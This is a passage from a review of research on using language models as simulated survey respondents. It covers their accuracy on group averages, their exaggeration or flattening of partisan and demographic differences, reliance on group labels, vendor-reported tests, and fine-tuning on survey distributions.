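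Two other experiments looked beyond voting. In one, GPT-3 wrote lists of words describing Democrats and Republicans. Readers judged 61.2% of its lists to be human-written, compared with 61.7% of the lists people had written. In the other, GPT-3 was given eleven of a respondent's answers in the form of an interview and supplied the twelfth. The strength of the association between pairs of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from the human figure by 0.026 on average. That is a good result, though the prompt contained many of each person's real answers.

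Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, made the best-known case against using such answers in place of survey data. They had ChatGPT 3.5, a fine-tuned model, answer about 30 times as each of 7,530 respondents from the 2016 and 2020 election studies. The questions were feeling thermometers, on which people rate groups such as Muslims or conservatives from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

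The simulated respondents' average ratings all fell within one standard deviation of the human average, and the groups were ranked in nearly the same order. One standard deviation is a loose standard because it is about 20 points on these questions. When Bisbee and colleagues divided the respondents by party and race, they found errors of 10 to 20 points. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats do, and many simulated Republicans were also too extreme.

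The simulated answers also varied too little, which would mislead anyone who used them to plan a study. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the gap between partisans' ratings of their own party and the other party has grown since 2012. In the human data, the gap grew by 7.8 points with a standard deviation of 31.4, so a study would need 129 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the growth. In the simulated data, the gap grew by 12.5 points with a standard deviation of 16.1, so the researcher would conclude that 16 people are enough. A real study of 16 people would have only about a 15% chance of detecting the change.

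Bisbee and colleagues then ran the regressions a political scientist would run, which estimate how much each trait changes a rating when the other traits stay the same. The simulated estimate differed significantly from the human one in 48% of cases, and in 32% of those cases, or about 15% of all estimates, it had the opposite sign. With thousands of respondents, even a small difference is significant, so the 48% figure is less worrying than it seems. The sign reversals are more serious, though some of them must involve traits with almost no effect. Estimates for ideology were fairly accurate, while those for traits such as education and income were often wrong.

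The same prompt gave different answers in July 2023 than in April. Where two ratings differed by 10 points in April, they differed by an average of 7.5 points in July. In June, before OpenAI updated the model, the average difference was still 9.3 points, so the update probably caused most of the change.

These two papers conflict less than their reputations suggest. Argyle and colleagues mostly tested whether a base model could predict how people vote, which their party nearly determines. Bisbee and colleagues tested whether a fine-tuned model could predict people's feelings toward social groups. Both found that a model can use a person's politics to predict their answers to political questions.

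Santurkar and colleagues asked models to answer 500 contentious OpinionQA questions as members of 22 American groups. Most of the models, though not the smallest base model, ada, moved closer to the group named in the prompt. The gains were modest and about the same size for every group, so the groups a model matched poorly by default were still matched worse than the others. The scoring also favored the models, because for each question and group it counted only the best of three prompt styles, which no one could pick without the human answers.

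### Exaggerated and flattened groups

The largest test by a polling organization came from Pew Research Center in September 2026. Pew built digital twins of its own panelists by giving a model each person's profile and earlier answers, then had the model complete new questionnaires (Wang, Yen and Ku, 2026, *Necessary for What?*). Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, conclude that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same report, adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

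Pew has a stake in this question. Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, states that only real people answer its surveys. But academics also report the finding about Republicans. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) had about 30 models answer 30 policy questions as respondents to a 2021 survey of more than 17,000 Americans, and report the results in an unfinished draft, *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* The table shows the error in the level of support for the typical (median) question, in percentage points.

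| Model | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.5 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8.4 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.7 | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |

These models behave like model X. Their errors of 20 or 30 points within the parties must mostly cancel, because their overall error is under seven points. Every model in the study had a larger error for Republicans than for Democrats. The best models predicted an individual's answer correctly 72% of the time, compared with about 57% for always guessing the majority view.

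Other studies found that models make groups look too similar. In Wang, Yen and Ku's study, 14 tuned models each answered for respondents to one or both of two American surveys, using up to 15 of the person's traits and eight of their earlier answers. The models kept the differences between groups in circumstances such as savings and debts, but shrank or even reversed differences in attitudes toward government and inequality, most of all between religious and ethnic groups. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, tested three models on ten surveys from the US and Canada and found that they exaggerated differences between groups on some topics and shrank them on others.

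Some of the conflict may come from how researchers record the answers. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability of support for a Democratic profile and 40% for a Republican one. Averaging the probabilities, as Wang, Yen and Ku did, gives a gap of 20 points, while taking the most likely answer for each profile gives a gap of 100. But Ratto found both errors within a single study, so this can't be the whole explanation. Models seem to exaggerate party differences more reliably than differences on other traits, perhaps because so much political writing is about how the parties differ.

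Ratto also compared the models with simply using the survey's overall average as the estimate for every group. The average was more accurate, which makes sense because most demographic groups are close to it on most questions. If 54% of women and 50% of all adults support a policy, the average is four points off for women, and a model has to do better than that to be worth using. The comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage, since nobody knows the average without doing the survey. But someone who already has a national poll could get less accurate estimates for groups by asking a model how they differ than by using the poll's overall average. The models were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

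Models reproduce the order of groups more easily than the levels. In the Eurobarometer study, *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, several models preserved much of the order of age and education groups on general attitudes to AI, even where the levels were badly wrong. They did worse on attitudes to specific uses of AI at work.

### Answering from the label

A model could reproduce a real difference between groups without using the other information it is given about each person. Wang, Yen and Ku tested this by shuffling the profiles, so that each respondent's earlier answers appeared beside another respondent's traits. They then sorted the simulated answers both by the respondent's real group and by the group in the prompt. The differences between groups mostly followed the label in the prompt. If a secular person's answers appear under the label "evangelical", the model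 tends to answer as it would for an evangelical.

Pollsters often check a synthetic sample for known differences between groups. A model that relies on group labels can pass this check but may then give false differences on a new question. *Plausible but Not Valid* found a related problem by changing one demographic trait in the profile at a time. The models' answers changed with every trait, even where the human data showed no such effect.

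The respondent's real profile was needed only for comparisons between groups. It added little to predictions of individual answers, and in the eleven models with public weights, most of the improvement in national estimates remained when the researchers replaced it with the profile of an unrelated person from census data. Using the real profile also makes respondents easier to identify. Four traits alone singled out 0.1% of the Pew respondents in the study and eight earlier answers alone singled out 18%, but the traits and answers together singled out 90%.

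### Rare groups and the order of traits

Companies sometimes promote synthetic respondents as a way to reach people whom surveys rarely find. Shor and colleagues emphatically reject this, citing GPT-3.5's answers for small groups such as Black Republicans, but their own figures are more mixed. Among Republicans, GPT-3.5's average error was slightly smaller for Black respondents (26.9 points) than for white respondents (29.0), even though Black Republicans are the rarer group. Among Democrats, the error was larger for Black respondents (20.8 points) than for white respondents (16.5). In this test, the error varied more by party than by how rare the group was.

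The evidence for their view is that the model identified the majority opinion of Black Republicans on only half of the 30 issues, compared with 83% for white Republicans. But the survey included only 121 Black Republicans, so the human figures have a margin of error of up to nine points. On some closely divided issues, the majority in the survey may not be the majority in the group. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use models to simulate rare groups, because the groups that are hardest to survey also have the least human data to check a simulation against.

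The draft also claims that reordering the traits in a profile can change the results by 10 percentage points or more. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the profiles of 200 respondents, with the traits in 100 random orders. Support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41% across these orders. The narrowest range on any question was about six points.

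These are the extremes of 100 runs. The standard deviation between runs was about two points on a typical question and four at most. Some of that variation would occur even if the order of traits stayed the same, since the percentage of heads in 200 coin tosses has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Repeating a single order 100 times would show how much of the variation comes from order. Until someone does that, the result is a good reason to average over several orders, but weak evidence that order alone can move a poll by 20 points.

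### The typical answer for a profile

Suchecki and Florès suggest why simulated samples can predict averages well but individuals badly. They built 14,000 profiles from respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as each person. They could then compare each simulated answer with that person's real answer and with the average answer predicted for someone with the same profile.

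| Correlation with | People's own answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predicted average for the profile | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| The matched person's answer | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |

The models were closer to the typical answer for a profile than real people with that profile were. Their correlations with individuals are low, but traits explained only 19% of the variance in people's answers, so even someone who knew the exact average for every profile would reach a correlation of only √0.19, or 0.44. If Gemini's answers reflected only the profile, its correlation with individuals would be about 0.59 × 0.44 = 0.26, close to the 0.28 it achieved.

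Traits influenced the simulated answers far more than real people's, producing 3.2 times as much variance in Gemini's answers and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. Simulated people of the same age, country, education and values rarely disagree, although real people who share those traits often do. Asking the model again adds little variety, since the variation between repeated answers was only 12% of the variation among real people with the same profile. When the researchers withheld the most influential trait, the second most influential usually took its place.

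The obvious remedy is to give the model more information about the person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) mentions an encouraging early result: twins built from interviews with over 1,000 people reached a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey. Relative accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. If people give the same answer again 80% of the time, a twin that is right 68% of the time scores 85%. Suchecki and Florès cite less encouraging results from 19 later studies of twins with detailed personal data, where the average correlation with the real person was about 0.2. The two measures are not comparable, because a twin can often be right just by giving popular answers, which does not improve its correlation.

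The choice of traits still matters. Sen and colleagues adapted the total survey error framework to simulations as TS2E, which traces errors to the stage of the design that produced them. According to Suchecki and Florès's summary of their test on votes in the 2024 US election, including attitudes such as party and ideology in the profile had the strongest and most consistent effect on performance. Bisbee and colleagues had found the same with feeling thermometers. Leaving out political traits greatly increased the errors for politically charged groups, while leaving out all the other traits made almost no difference.

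Weighting can do only a limited amount because census targets cover traits such as age and education, while the traits that make simulated answers accurate are political. A researcher needs a survey to find out how many people have each combination of these political traits. A simulation that needs good profiles therefore depends on the response rates and weights of some human survey, even if nobody asks its respondents the new question.

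### Tests by companies with something to sell

Several of the most quoted figures come from firms with an interest in the result, such as Verasight, which sells access to a panel of human respondents. Its paper *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that a digital-twin system called THESEUS came within about two points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less familiar questions. The errors were 6.6 points overall and between 10.4 and 13.8 points for the three party groups. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, as one would expect if the system gives wrong answers for the profiles it simulates.

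Those results agree with independent work, except that Verasight found that the system pulled every party toward an even split, whereas Pew's twins exaggerated the differences between groups. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports a second test, in which simulated polls missed the margin in 14 races by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages (both figures are root mean square errors, which give large misses extra weight). This test is less convincing because, with only 14 races, a difference of that size could easily be chance.

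Some firms report better results. PyMC Labs, a consulting firm, and the consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive developed a method in which a model answers in free text and a program converts the text into a rating. Suchecki and Florès cite the firms' results from 57 surveys about personal care products, in which the method ranked people's intention to buy about 90% as reliably as people repeat their own answers. This may well be true without implying anything about opinion on abortion, because a client who wants toothpastes ranked is looking for the typical answer. Florès, too, is affiliated with a company, FlashInsight, as well as a university.

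### Base and tuned models as respondents

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tuned models. Tuning narrows the range of answers a model gives, which could explain why simulated people with the same profile agree so much. Base models did better in the direct comparisons by Grief-Albert and colleagues and by Ziaei, but neither comparison used many questions.

As with default answers, a base model can score well by spreading its answers evenly. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a policy. A base model that gives 50% for both parties is off by 20 points for each, while a tuned model that gives 95% and 5% is off by 25. The base model scores better even though naming the party had no effect on its answers, and only the tuned model correctly identifies which party is more supportive. A fair comparison would report both the error within each group and the size of the gap between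 groups.

A base model may also need a different kind of prompt from a tuned model. Argyle and colleagues wrote first-person descriptions and interview transcripts, which a base model can continue, while an instruction to adopt a persona suits a tuned model. When Bisbee and colleagues changed "You are" to "I am" in prompts for ChatGPT, a tuned model, it exaggerated polarization less, but its overall error rose. Comparing the two kinds of model with the same prompt could therefore put either at a disadvantage.

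### Training on survey answers

Another approach is to fine-tune a model on survey results. Each training example contains a group, a question and the share of the group that chose each option. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between those shares and the model's probabilities, calculated with natural logarithms.

If 62% of Republicans support a policy, a model that assigns a 95% probability to the answer "support" has a loss of 0.51, and one that assigns it 60% has a loss of less than 0.001. Unlike preference tuning, this objective penalizes a model for assigning too much probability to the most popular answer.

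*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) introduced SubPOP, a dataset for training models to predict how groups answer survey questions. It contains 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairs of a group and its answers, mostly from Pew's panel. Training on SubPOP reduced the distance between the models' answers and people's by up to 46% compared with other methods. The improvement carried over to groups left out of the training and to questions from a different survey, the General Social Survey.

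Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) did something similar for countries in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*. They trained models on national results for some survey questions and had them predict the results for others. These models did substantially better on new questions, new countries and a survey that was not in the training data than models without this training. Even the best ones still had difficulty, especially with new questions.

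This training reduces the error on new questions and unseen groups, but even SubPOP's best result leaves more than half of the original distance. The improvement probably depends on how new the question is. Pew has asked about guns, immigration and abortion many times, and a "new" question about background checks may closely resemble several old ones. A harder test would leave whole topics out of training and use only questions written after the training data ends. It should also compare the model with a simple rule that copies each group's answer to the most similar old question. A cheap substitute for a poll would be most valuable for questions about very recent events, such as something that happened last week, but past surveys help least with those questions.

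If the training data include women, young people and Southerners, a model may predict the opinions of young Southern women well by combining what it has learned, even if it hasn't seen that specific group. It has less information about a small religious community whose opinions don't follow from those of larger groups, and surveys usually include too few members of such a community to check the model's answers.

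Fine-tuning on one question at a time also can't teach a model which answers tend to occur together in the same person, so good scores on each question need not reduce the respondent coverage gap. A model trained to match a survey also learns the survey's errors. If Pew's panelists are more civically engaged than other Americans, the tuned model will simulate people who are too engaged, and testing it on more questions from the same panel will count that error as accuracy.
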